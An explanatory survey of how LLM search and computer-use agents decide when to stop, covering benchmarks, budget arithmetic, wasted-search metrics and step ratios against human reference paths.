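# Stopping rules and search budgets for LLM agents

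## How LLM agents search, and how a run ends

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in a loop. It reasons about what to do next, takes an action such as a web search or a click, reads the result, and repeats. People use agents to answer questions that no single web page answers, and to operate websites and apps for them. The loop itself doesn't determine how many times it should repeat. A stopping rule is a condition that ends the loop, and a search budget is a limit on the searches, clicks, time or money the agent may use. Agents often continue after new steps have stopped helping, and sometimes stop when a few more steps would have produced the answer.

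### The loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its usual form. It prompted a language model to write a short thought before each action. The model could search Wikipedia for a page and receive its first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page and receive the next sentence containing it, or finish with an answer.

One of the worked examples written for the prompt asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The agent first thinks that a search for Milhouse should be enough. The search returns a description of the character with nothing about the name, so the agent decides to look up the words "named after". That lookup returns a sentence about President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. The agent's third action ends the run with the answer "Richard Nixon".

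An agent that operates an app goes through the same loop with different actions. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment on an emulated Android phone. One of its tasks is to create a calendar event with a given date, hour, title, description and length. The agent receives a screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen, and it can tap, scroll, type, open an app or go back. A run might open the calendar, tap the button for a new event, fill in the fields one at a time, save, and check the next screen. The agent then issues a "status" action declaring the task complete, and a separate program checks this by looking for the event in the app's stored data. Unnecessary steps are riskier here than in a Wikipedia search because they can change stored data, for example by saving the event twice.

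A step is one action together with its result. In a search agent it is usually one tool call, meaning a request that the model writes out and other software carries out. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that runs these calls, hands back the results and can refuse to run any more. The full record of a run is its trajectory, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write as

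ξ = (τ₁, a₁, o₁, τ₂, a₂, o₂, …, τ_T, a_T)

where τ is the reasoning at a step, a the action and o the observation that comes back. At each step the model receives the question plus everything in this record so far.

All of that has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the experiments by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, a search returned five results of up to 512 tokens each, so one search could add 2,560 tokens and thirty searches about 77,000. Search results took up 66 to 85% of the context that their six agents used. An extra search also adds to the cost of every later step, because its results stay in the context.

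Counting steps is complicated because some models send several queries in one turn. In the same experiments, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 averaged 1.87 queries per search turn, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged exactly one. gpt-oss-120b sent 1.6 times as many queries in total but needed three times as many turns, so a limit on turns would have restricted it much more than a limit on queries.

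### Six recurring benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of checking the outcome. Six of them come up again and again in work on stopping:

- HotpotQA: 113,000 questions from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) that require combining several Wikipedia documents.
- BrowseComp: 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check; *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes how human question writers made them.
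- BrowseComp-Plus: 830 of the BrowseComp questions, which Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) paired with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.
- WebArena: 812 tasks from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) on working replicas of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system.
- OSWorld: 369 tasks from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in real desktop software such as spreadsheets, mail and a browser.
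- AndroidWorld: 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, the calendar among them.

BrowseComp-Plus is especially useful for studying when to stop because it has a list of the documents that hold the evidence for each question, which the live web lacks. Human annotators marked these documents, about six per question on average, so researchers can tell whether each search found new evidence.

### Three ways a run ends

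A run ends because the agent decides to end it, because the harness stops it, or because something breaks.

Each of these environments gives the agent an action that ends the run. In *ReAct* it is "finish". WebArena has a "stop" action, listed in *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), that carries the answer. OSWorld has DONE and FAIL, and AndroidWorld's status action can also report that a task is infeasible. Giving up is sometimes correct. OSWorld gives credit to an agent that declares failure on an infeasible task, and WebArena includes requests such as finding the phone number of a shop whose site does not list one. An agent deciding whether to stop therefore has to judge both whether it has finished the task and whether the task can be finished.

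The harness ends a run when the agent reaches a set limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their OSWorld experiments. Rawles and colleagues typically allowed twice as many steps as human annotators needed for the same task. Liu, Zhu and colleagues limited runs to 128 turns and 150 minutes. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave search agents 100 calls for each of two tools and ended the run when the calls for either tool ran out. A run that reaches its limit can still produce an answer. In one version of the method that Yao and colleagues tested, if the agent had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA, the system sampled several answers from the model's own reasoning, without searching, and took the most common one.

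Most breakdowns are caused by context overflow, where the record of the run outgrows the context window. Among the six agents that Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested, the share of runs that ended without an answer, for any reason, ranged from 0.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 38.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch. Overflow caused the great majority of Tongyi DeepResearch's unanswered runs. Many of the runs that overflowed had already retrieved a document good enough to answer from. Tool errors can also end a run, but often they only waste a step. For example, the harness rejected about one in nine of Tongyi DeepResearch's search calls because their format was wrong.

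### Two opposite errors

Over-exploration means taking steps whose expected benefit no longer justifies the resources they use. Papers on search call it over-searching, and *SAAS* (2026) distinguishes two forms: searching on a question that needs no search, and continuing to search once the agent has enough information. Search also makes models worse at declining questions that have no answer, though it makes them more accurate on questions that have one, according to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026).

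Premature stopping means ending a run when further steps within the budget would probably have improved the result. Liu, Wang and their co-workers saw apparent premature stopping on BrowseComp. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 14 of its 100 available searches on average and answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. It stopped because it judged that its answer was sufficient or that it was stuck, although it had room left in its context window. When the researchers showed the agent its remaining budget, accuracy rose to 14.6%, which suggests that at least some of the unused searches would have helped.

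*HALT* (2026) studies the same error using an automatic check of whether the retrieved material covers the question. A search agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model stopped before passing that check on 51% of HotpotQA questions and 79% of questions in MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. Not all of these stops were mistakes, since a model can know an answer without having found support for it.

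Agents can give up on feasible tasks or persist with impossible ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 on WebArena with and without an instruction to stop if it believed a task was impossible. The instruction raised the share of impossible tasks it handled correctly from 44.4% to 77.8%. But with the instruction, GPT-4 also wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, and its success rate on feasible tasks fell from 13.0% to 8.6%. Its overall success rate fell from 14.4% to 11.7%.

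That overall result depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The percentages imply that only 36 of the 812 tasks were impossible, and that with the instruction the agent got 12 more of those right and 34 fewer of the others. At the same success rates, the instruction would have raised the overall score on any benchmark where more than about 12% of the tasks were impossible.

The difficulty remains with current models, which are far stronger than GPT-4. As Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out, a long run that is nearing its answer can look much like one that never found the right direction. As long as the two look alike, stopping agents sooner will also end some runs that were about to succeed, and letting them run longer will spend more compute on runs that would have failed anyway.

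A better signal can reduce both errors. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores how useful each search's results are and uses a separate control for each error. One control instructs the agent to stop searching after several low-scoring results in a row, and the other instructs it to search once more if it tries to answer while further evidence would still help. However, making an agent continue does not guarantee a better answer. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an outside program kept two runs going after the agent had tried to stop, and one of them still returned the baseline as its answer.

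### When another search pays

Both definitions rest on a comparison of benefit and cost, and the simplest version looks one step ahead. Let V be the value of a correct answer, c the cost of one more search, p the chance of being correct if the agent answers now, and p′ the chance after one more search. The search pays if

(p′ − p) × V > c

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and each search subtracts 0.05. Another search is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points. Going from 60% to 70% produces a net gain of 0.05, while going from 60% to 63% produces a net loss of 0.02. If wrong answers do harm and are worth −1 rather than 0, each point of added accuracy is worth twice as much, so a search is worthwhile if it adds more than two and a half points.

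The same arithmetic can be applied to money and to a whole budget. Liu and colleagues found that raising the limit for their Gemini agent from 10 to 100 calls per tool increased the average cost of a BrowseComp question from 5.2 to 9.9 cents and accuracy from 10.3% to 12.6%. That is 4.7 cents more per question for a gain of 2.3 percentage points, or about two dollars per additional correct answer, so the higher limit is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than that. The two-dollar figure is rough because accuracy at the higher limit varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs.

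Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too early. In the Milhouse example, the first search barely raised the chance of a correct answer, because the passage it returned left out the origin of the name. Judged alone, the search would have failed the test. But it opened the page where the lookup then found Nixon, and the two steps together were clearly worth taking. Most questions in HotpotQA and BrowseComp need several documents, so steps like this first search are common.

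The larger obstacle is that neither probability is available to the agent. Chen and colleagues asked agents on BrowseComp-Plus to state their confidence in each answer and compared it with their accuracy. The calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 9% for GPT-5 with the better of two search tools and 69% for GPT-4.1 with the weaker one. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would only have p, because p′ depends on a result that the agent has not received yet. It is possible to estimate p′, but the estimates have errors of their own. Stopping rules therefore replace the unknown gain with something observable, such as the number of steps so far, the share of documents that are new, or the parts of the question that still lack evidence.

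## What over-exploration is, and how it is measured in web search

An agent can't know what its next search will find, but researchers can check after a run what each search found. Liu and Zhu did this using the documents marked as evidence in BrowseComp-Plus. They classified the searches in 4,980 runs, in which six agents each attempted the benchmark's 830 questions once.

### Episodes and the wasted tail

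Liu and Zhu divide a run into episodes. An episode is one search plus any documents that the agent opens before its next search. Let R_k be the set of evidence documents that turn up in episode k, and C_k the set of all evidence documents found in the first k episodes. An episode is

- productive if R_k contains at least one document that is not in C_(k−1);
- redundant if R_k contains evidence documents, but all of them are already in C_(k−1);
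- unproductive if R_k is empty.

The wasted tail is all the episodes after the last productive one. If a run has M episodes and the last productive one is number k*, the tail is M − k* episodes long. Suppose an agent makes ten searches. Searches 1, 2 and 4 each find a new evidence document, search 6 returns one of these again, and the other six find nothing relevant. The run has three productive episodes, one redundant and six unproductive. Its wasted tail is six episodes long, from search 5 to search 10. Search 3 was unproductive but isn't part of the tail, because search 4 found new evidence.

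Calling a search "wasted" is a judgement in hindsight, and it is sometimes too harsh. A search that rules out a wrong candidate counts as unproductive, even if the agent needed to rule it out. For example, one question had the answer "mountain bluebird", the state bird of Idaho, and described the state through clues such as its population growth. Kimi K2.6 tested a series of states and capitals against the clues and reached Idaho after 37 searches. Most of the searches about other states probably count as unproductive, even though the agent found the answer by ruling those states out.

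### What the six agents did

All six agents are open-weight models, and they used the same harness, document collection and search tool. GPT-4o compared their final answers with the correct ones. Besides the evidence documents, the annotators had marked a stricter set of gold documents, about three per question, whose content is enough to derive the answer.

| Agent | Correct answers | Median searches per question | Gold documents found |
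|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 78.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 63.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 64.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 52.0% |

The most accurate agent searched the least, and the least accurate searched the most. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence, depending on the agent. Unproductive episodes made up 50 to 70% of the total, and redundant ones made up 20 to 29%.

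These percentages exaggerate the problem, because each question has only about six evidence documents. A run of 30 searches can hardly have more than six productive episodes, so at least 80% of its searches will add nothing however well the agent works. The position of the evidence within the run is more informative. In the median run, the agent found its last new evidence document between the third and the ninth episode, depending on the agent. The median number of episodes after that was one for GLM 5.1 and 19 for gpt-oss-120b. Because gold documents also tend to turn up early, Liu and Zhu estimate that with a limit of 20 searches, each agent would have lost at most about 14% of its correct answers.

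Incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones on average, but their last new evidence arrived only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later than in correct runs. Most of the extra length therefore came after the last new evidence.

Hard questions produce both long runs and wrong answers, but the link between the two remains when agents are compared on the same question. Where agents disagreed, the ones that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average. This does not show that searching less makes an agent more accurate since, as Liu and Zhu point out, an agent may search for a long time because it is failing. Across the six agents, accuracy was strongly correlated with the share of evidence an agent found in its first 25 episodes (0.99) and only weakly with the amount of text in its context (0.16). Six agents are very few for a correlation, though a gap that wide is unlikely to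 be due to chance.

Liu and Zhu repeated the test on the open web with 200 BrowseComp questions, a commercial search service and the four agents that finished within the researchers' budget. Because there were no marked documents, they had a language model judge whether each step found an important new fact and whether the facts together were sufficient. GLM 5.1 again had the highest accuracy, 64.0%, and made the fewest calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the most, 81, and answered 61.5% correctly. Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3.5 reached 42.5% and 30.5%. The correlation between accuracy and number of calls was 0.12, so extra calls brought no obvious benefit, but four agents are too few to conclude much more.

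Logs from real use show repeated searches, but not which searches were wasted, because they contain no correct answers. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests, grouped into 3.97 million sessions, that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research on such agents. Of the sessions with more than one search, over 90% had at most ten. Fact-finding sessions had the most near-duplicate queries, and the repetition grew as a session went on. So agents repeat themselves in short sessions too, although a session of ten searches leaves little room for a tail like gpt-oss-120b's.

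### Asking for the answer early

The wasted tail is based on documents, but an agent can have the right documents before it has worked out the answer. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) measures finding the documents and working out the answer separately for seven agents.

To find out when an answer became available, they asked for it at each step on a side branch. The branch starts from a copy of the run so far. A message informs the agent that it has reached its maximum context length, and asks for the most likely answer, or "no candidate" if the evidence is insufficient. The researchers record the reply and discard the branch, and the original run continues as if nobody had asked. The share of correct replies at step t is the intermediate accuracy. Alongside it they computed intermediate recall,

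R_t = |D_g ∩ D_1:t| / |D_g|

where D_g is the set of relevant documents and D_1:t the set of documents retrieved up to step t. In one run that they use as an illustration, the agent answered after 23 steps, although the answer had been available at step 8.

Recall rose in the first steps and then levelled off on BrowseComp-Plus, on 74 topics that require combining several translated news documents, and on 100 legal queries from Thomson Reuters. Accuracy could be measured only on BrowseComp-Plus. Four of the seven agents came close to their final accuracy within several steps but kept going. A fifth, AgentCPM-Explore, also came close early but tended to stop when it had found the answer.

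The remaining two, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch, grew more accurate throughout their runs. Their recall had flattened like the others', so the later steps may have helped them use evidence they had already found. If so, part of what Liu and Zhu count as wasted tail was useful to Tongyi DeepResearch.

Soudani and colleagues also sorted every retrieved document by whether it was relevant and whether the agent had seen it before. Over the first 20 steps, the agents retrieved fewer new documents, both relevant and irrelevant, and more that they had already seen. Eventually they found no new relevant documents. They were repeatedly searching the same small region of the collection.

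A correct reply on the side branch shows that the model would have been right if forced to answer, but not that it had good grounds for the answer, so it doesn't prove that the later steps were wasted. An agent that guesses correctly at step 8 and then spends some steps checking the guess may be behaving sensibly, especially where a wrong answer does harm, though fifteen steps of checking is a lot.

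### Tokens per correct answer

Neither measure includes cost. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* proposes one that does, called tokens per correctness (TPC). It is the total cost of a set of questions divided by the number of correct responses:

TPC = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / (number of correct responses)

Here g is the number of tokens the model generates for a question, x is the number it reads, and s is the number of searches it makes. The model responds correctly if it gives the right answer, or if it abstains (declines to answer) when the question has no answer.

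Suppose a model answers four questions, and for each it generates 200 tokens, reads 2,000 tokens and searches once. Each question costs 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200, so if the model gets three right, TPC is 4,800 / 3 = 1,600. If the model makes a second search and reads another 2,000 tokens for each question, the total cost rises to 8,800. If it still gets three right, TPC is about 2,930. If the second search corrects the fourth answer, TPC is 2,200, which is still higher than the original 1,600.

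The paper treats a rising TPC as a sign of over-searching even when accuracy improves. This is stricter than asking whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra tokens. In the example, the second round of searches used 4,000 tokens to get one more correct answer, which is worthwhile for anyone who values a correct answer at more than that. The paper notes that the acceptable amount of searching depends on the use, and is higher for a medical diagnosis than for casual conversation. The weight of 500 per search also looks too low. The paper derives it from prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million generated tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens.

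To apply the measure, the researchers built OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary information, such as whether a question about the capital of Georgia means the country or the US state. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and topic. They then tested nine models with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia, allowing up to ten searches per question.

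With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and average TPC doubled from 382 to 765. Abstention on the unanswerable questions fell by 12.8% in relative terms, according to the paper. Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained on 60.8% of these questions without search and 27.5% with it. Abstention fell for most of the nine models, but usually only slightly. Excluding Hermes3-3B, the average drop was about 2.5 percentage points, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly.

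Allowing more searches made over-exploration worse. The researchers varied the maximum number of search turns for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Raising the limit from 3 to 19 nearly doubled TPC, while overall accuracy slipped from about 61% to 60%. Abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with a limit of 19.

In a separate test, they took questions that six models had answered correctly and cut each series of searches short to find the smallest number that gave the same result. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70% but only about a quarter of a search. BrowseComp questions are much harder, and the waste there is much larger in absolute terms.

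The retrieved text helps explain why search discourages abstention. People rarely publish a page saying that something is unknown. For unanswerable questions, only 13 to 22% of the retrieved documents gave any indication that there was no answer. Models abstained 89 to 99% of the time, depending on the model, when all the documents they retrieved gave that indication, but 16 to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer.

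Most of these models are now old, but newer, stronger ones also rarely abstain. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, took 557 questions that Wikipedia can answer and removed the passages containing the answers from the search index. An ordinary search tool still returns its five best matches when the answer is missing, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on only 0.4 to 2.3% of the questions. Their willingness to answer was partly justified, since they answered 28 to 42% correctly from memory. They gave a wrong or hedged answer on another 35 to 53%, though the automatic scoring was strict and probably overstates this share.

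The researchers then changed the tool so that it reported when it had found nothing reliable. Averaged over the two question sets, abstention rose from 23% to 97% for the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence worked better for these two, raising abstention to 17.3%. Reporting failed searches did not reliably reduce searching either. On one of the question sets, Sonnet 5.5's searches per question rose from 2.2 to 4.3.

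### Searching on with and without the answer

Over-exploration is hardest to define when a run has not found its answer. Between 48% and 64% of the incorrect runs in Liu and Zhu's study, depending on the agent, never retrieved a gold document, which gave the agent good reason to keep looking. Liu and Zhu call these long tails "rational continuation under failed retrieval", not simply failures to stop.

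The comparison of benefit and cost shows when they are right. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, the others 2.2%. Suppose, then, that finding a gold document raises an agent's chance of being correct from 2.2% to 73.8%, that a correct answer is worth 1 and that a search costs 0.05. If h is the chance that the next search finds such a document, the search pays when

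h × (0.738 − 0.022) > 0.05

which means when h is above roughly 7%. A promising new line of inquiry may well have that chance. Another paraphrase of a query that has already failed several times probably doesn't. Whether the agent is over-exploring therefore depends on what it is about to search for.

If an agent's answer is already 95% likely to be correct, even a perfect search can raise that probability by only five percentage points. At the same cost, no search is worth making, whatever the query.

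Searching is redundant if the agent continues after it has retrieved enough to answer, and futile if it continues without the answer, using queries that can't find it. Both terms describe a stretch of a run, so redundant searching can include episodes that Liu and Zhu would label unproductive.

Soudani and colleagues describe one run that is a clear case of redundant searching. The question gave the statistics of a World Cup match and asked for the losing team's assistant coach. By step 12 the agent had settled on the correct name, Sergio Costa of South Korea, and should have stopped. Instead it kept searching for confirmation that the video referee had checked a first-half goal, and the search at that step returned no new documents.

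Another of their questions was about an actress whom the authorities prosecuted, together with her second husband, over a play the couple produced in the early 1970s. The agent spent 89 steps on generic queries about prosecuted actresses, found none of the seven relevant documents and gave no answer. Stopping at step 20 would have saved 69 steps but still produced no answer. Soudani and colleagues ran the question again with a controller, a program that monitors the run and can redirect or end it. The controller inferred that the country was probably under political repression at the time, and after trying Turkey it suggested a search for Greek actresses whom the military junta had imprisoned. That search returned five relevant documents, and the agent correctly named Tzeni Karezi after 13 steps.

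Changing the direction of a search helps only if the new direction is a good one. On one question, Kimi K2.6 made 90 searches and changed direction 54 times without finding the person it needed. GLM 5.1 answered the same question with 37 searches by fixing one clue at a time. Across all questions, agents that often changed direction were no less accurate than the rest, so telling an agent to try something different does not fully solve the problem.

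Sometimes no query can succeed because the collection doesn't contain the information. In a third run from Soudani and colleagues, the agent had identified the actor Edward Norton and was trying to confirm which university the director of his first film had attended, but no document included this. The agent reworded the query for about 30 more steps while the controller kept proposing new angles.

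Such searching can lower accuracy as well as cost money. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on questions with all supporting documents removed from the search results. With search, every model did worse than it did from memory alone, and none scored above 10% even when a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct. The irrelevant results apparently led models to abandon correct answers they could give from memory.

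It is harder to say how much of the problem is futile searching. Liu and Zhu attribute 52 to 64% of five agents' errors, and 48% of Kimi K2.6's, to never retrieving a gold document. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had researchers examine 1,243 failed runs from eight open-weight models, and attribute only 22.8% to evidence that the agent never looked for. In a quarter of the runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text.

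Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. If an agent commits to a wrong candidate early and so never searches for the right one, Liu and Zhu count a retrieval failure, while Liang and colleagues may blame the early commitment. Liang and colleagues also kept only runs that ended in a wrong answer and whose record showed the decisive mistake, which leaves out runs that gave no answer. Their figures still show that many long runs fit neither the case of Sergio Costa nor that of the Greek actress. On average, the agents made 16.7 tool calls after the decisive mistake, or 45.4% of all calls. Stopping such a run earlier gives the same wrong answer with fewer tool calls. To get the right answer, the agent has to go back and check its candidate against the question.

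In the training experiments of *SAAS*, a model rewarded only for correct answers came to make about half of its searches after it already had sufficient evidence. A fixed penalty on search calls reduced the number of searches but also lowered accuracy, because the model skipped searches it needed. *SAAS* instead proposes penalising only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt at the same question, and applying no penalty when the evidence is unclear on whether searching is needed.

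Liu and Zhu also recommend that when searches stop bringing new evidence, the agent should stop if it has found the evidence and rewrite its queries if it hasn't. After the first gold document, 58 to 74% of episodes added nothing new, which sets an upper limit on how many of those episodes stopping could avoid. But an agent at work has no list of gold documents, and it sees the same documents coming back in both cases. The cases differ in whether the agent has an answer that the evidence supports, and an agent that has settled on a wrong candidate will often believe that it does.

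## Extra and repeated steps in websites and apps

Researchers compare the length of an agent's run on a website or app with a reference path for the same task, because there is usually no list of evidence documents to check each step against. The reference path is either the route a person took or the shortest route somebody could work out. If a person books a table in 8 clicks and the agent needs 20, the step ratio is 2.5.

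This ratio measures more than over-exploration. An agent that misses a button and clicks again has added a step, but the second click was worth making. A stopping rule can't remove such steps, so the type of extra step matters as well as the number.

### Reference paths written by hand

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, wrote out a path for each of the 369 OSWorld tasks. Most tasks came with a source, such as a forum thread explaining how to change a browser setting, and the researchers translated its instructions into clicks and keystrokes. They worked out the remaining paths themselves. Two graduate students checked each other's paths, then performed every one to confirm that it passed OSWorld's automatic test.

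The researchers then scored 16 agents from their published runs:

WES⁺ = (1/n) × Σ r × (t_exp / t_actual)

Here n is the number of tasks, r is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't, t_exp is the length of the reference path, and t_actual is the number of steps the agent took. With Gemini 2.5, the open-source agent Agent S2 completed 41.4% of the tasks and had a WES⁺ of 28.2%. Dividing the completion rate by the WES⁺ gives a step ratio of about 1.5. Abhyankar and her co-workers put the ratio at 1.4 to 2.7 across the leading agents.

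The typical excess may be larger than that, because this division produces a harmonic mean, which gives long runs little weight. Suppose an agent completes two tasks, one in the reference number of steps and the other in four times as many. The ordinary average of the two ratios is 2.5, but this method gives 1.6.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. Clicking on a spreadsheet cell, typing a formula and filling the column are three actions, but an agent could plan all three from one screenshot. When Abhyankar and colleagues counted such a group as one step, the average reference path in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc fell from 13.6 steps to 5.9. Against the grouped paths, Agent S2's ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and InfantAgent's from 2.7 to 4.3.

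Late steps are also slower, because the record is longer by then. In a separate test of Agent S2 on 37 tasks, late steps took up to three times as long as early ones. One run, which set up a user account with access to a single folder, used all 50 permitted steps and took over 40 minutes.

### Comparisons with people

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with people who had never used the software before. The researchers work for UiPath, an automation company whose own agent was among those tested. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date, and 90 complex ones, such as compiling sales figures from several pages or creating an expense report. People averaged 5.6 steps on the simple tasks and 41.4 on the complex ones. The agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

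The lower ratio on complex tasks doesn't show that the agents were more efficient there, because they completed only 9 to 19% of those tasks, compared with 67 to 85% of the simple ones. If the ratio includes failed runs, which is unclear, an agent that gives up halfway lowers its ratio. The human step count is also an easy baseline to match, since people completed only 61.2% of the complex tasks and probably used some of their steps learning to navigate unfamiliar software.

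For *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) performed the WebArena tasks themselves and recorded paths for 794 of the 812, averaging 7.92 steps. WebArena's own agent, which chooses one action at a time, averaged 15.02 steps (1.9 times the human average), and an agent that wrote a full plan before starting averaged 20.21 (2.6 times). The agents' averages appear to include failed runs. The gap would probably have been wider if the harness had not stopped every run at 30 steps. Both agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, so these results are weak evidence about current agents. The success rates are also hard to interpret, because the paper reports 38.41% for WebArena's agent overall but no more than 12.33% on any of the five sites.

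One task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The planning agent included an unnecessary step for noting down the walking time, which a person does just by looking at the screen. It left out the step that switches the map to walking directions, without which the answer is wrong. The extra step and the missing one cancel out in a step count.

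An agent can also match a person's number of steps while doing something quite different. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to complete two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's conversational assistant, then had LLM agents repeat the tasks using those people's profiles. The agents took a similar number of turns and usually reached the same decision on whether to buy. But they often explored a more diverse set of products, and only about 2% of the person-agent pairs chose the same one. A step ratio would not show this wider search. These agents were imitating particular shoppers, so agents told only to find a good product may behave differently.

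### The runs that a success-only ratio leaves out

Many step ratios cover only successful runs, because it is hard to say how long a failed run should have been. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, used this definition:

E = the average of S / Ŝ over the tasks that the agent completed

where S is the agent's number of steps and Ŝ is the number a human annotator needed. They tested six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, had a ratio of 2.6 and took up to 44 minutes on hard tasks. The other agents had ratios of about 1.0, so by this measure they were as efficient as people.

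The agents with low ratios were also less successful. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, while the other four completed about 30% each. Xue and colleagues observed that the agents with low ratios tended to commit to one approach and get stuck at dead ends. The ratio excludes those runs because they failed. For Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and the open-source agent Browser Use, failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows.

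The ratio can be misleading. In an invented example, two agents attempt ten tasks that each take a person 10 steps. The first agent completes three tasks in 10 steps each and spends 50 steps on each of the seven it fails. Its ratio is a perfect 1.0, but it has used 380 steps, or 127 per completed task. The second completes six tasks in 26 steps each and spends 52 steps on each of the four it fails. Its ratio is 2.6, but it has used 364 steps, or 61 per completed task.

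The successful runs may not be comparable either, because an agent that completes 30% of the tasks has probably completed the easiest ones, which give it fewer chances to go wrong. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both agents completed and report the length of failed runs separately.

Abhyankar and her co-workers also reported a second score, for failed runs, based on the share of the permitted steps they used. Together with the success rates, this score implies that Agent S2's failed runs averaged about 22 steps with Gemini 2.5 and 32 with Claude 3.7, out of a possible 50. On successful runs, the two versions' step ratios were much closer, at about 1.5 and 1.7.

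### Where the steps go

A ratio for the whole run doesn't show which part of the task took too long. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which an agent has to complete in order. One task, for example, is to create a workbook of quarterly figures, add totals and a chart, and then use the figures in a report and a presentation. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided which subgoal each step was aimed at and whether the step completed it. Some subgoals are infeasible, for example because they call for a menu option that doesn't exist.

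The table shows seven of the 14 models. A task counts as completed if the agent achieved all its feasible subgoals.

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Cost per task | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed feasible subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 67.1 | $5.60 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 108.7 | $2.47 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
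| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76.0 | $3.36 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53.3 | $9.56 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 60.2 | $0.51 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 75.0 | $0.20 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 201.3 | $1.04 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

All 14 models spent more steps on an infeasible subgoal than on one they completed. The median across the models was 6.6 steps for a completed subgoal, 12.4 for a feasible one that the agent failed, and 21.5 for an infeasible one. Some difference is expected, because an agent stops working on a subgoal once it is completed but can work on an impossible one until it gives up or runs out of steps. The infeasible figures are also probably the least reliable, because the judge model agreed closely with human annotators on which subgoal a step was aimed at, but much less on whether the subgoal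 was feasible.

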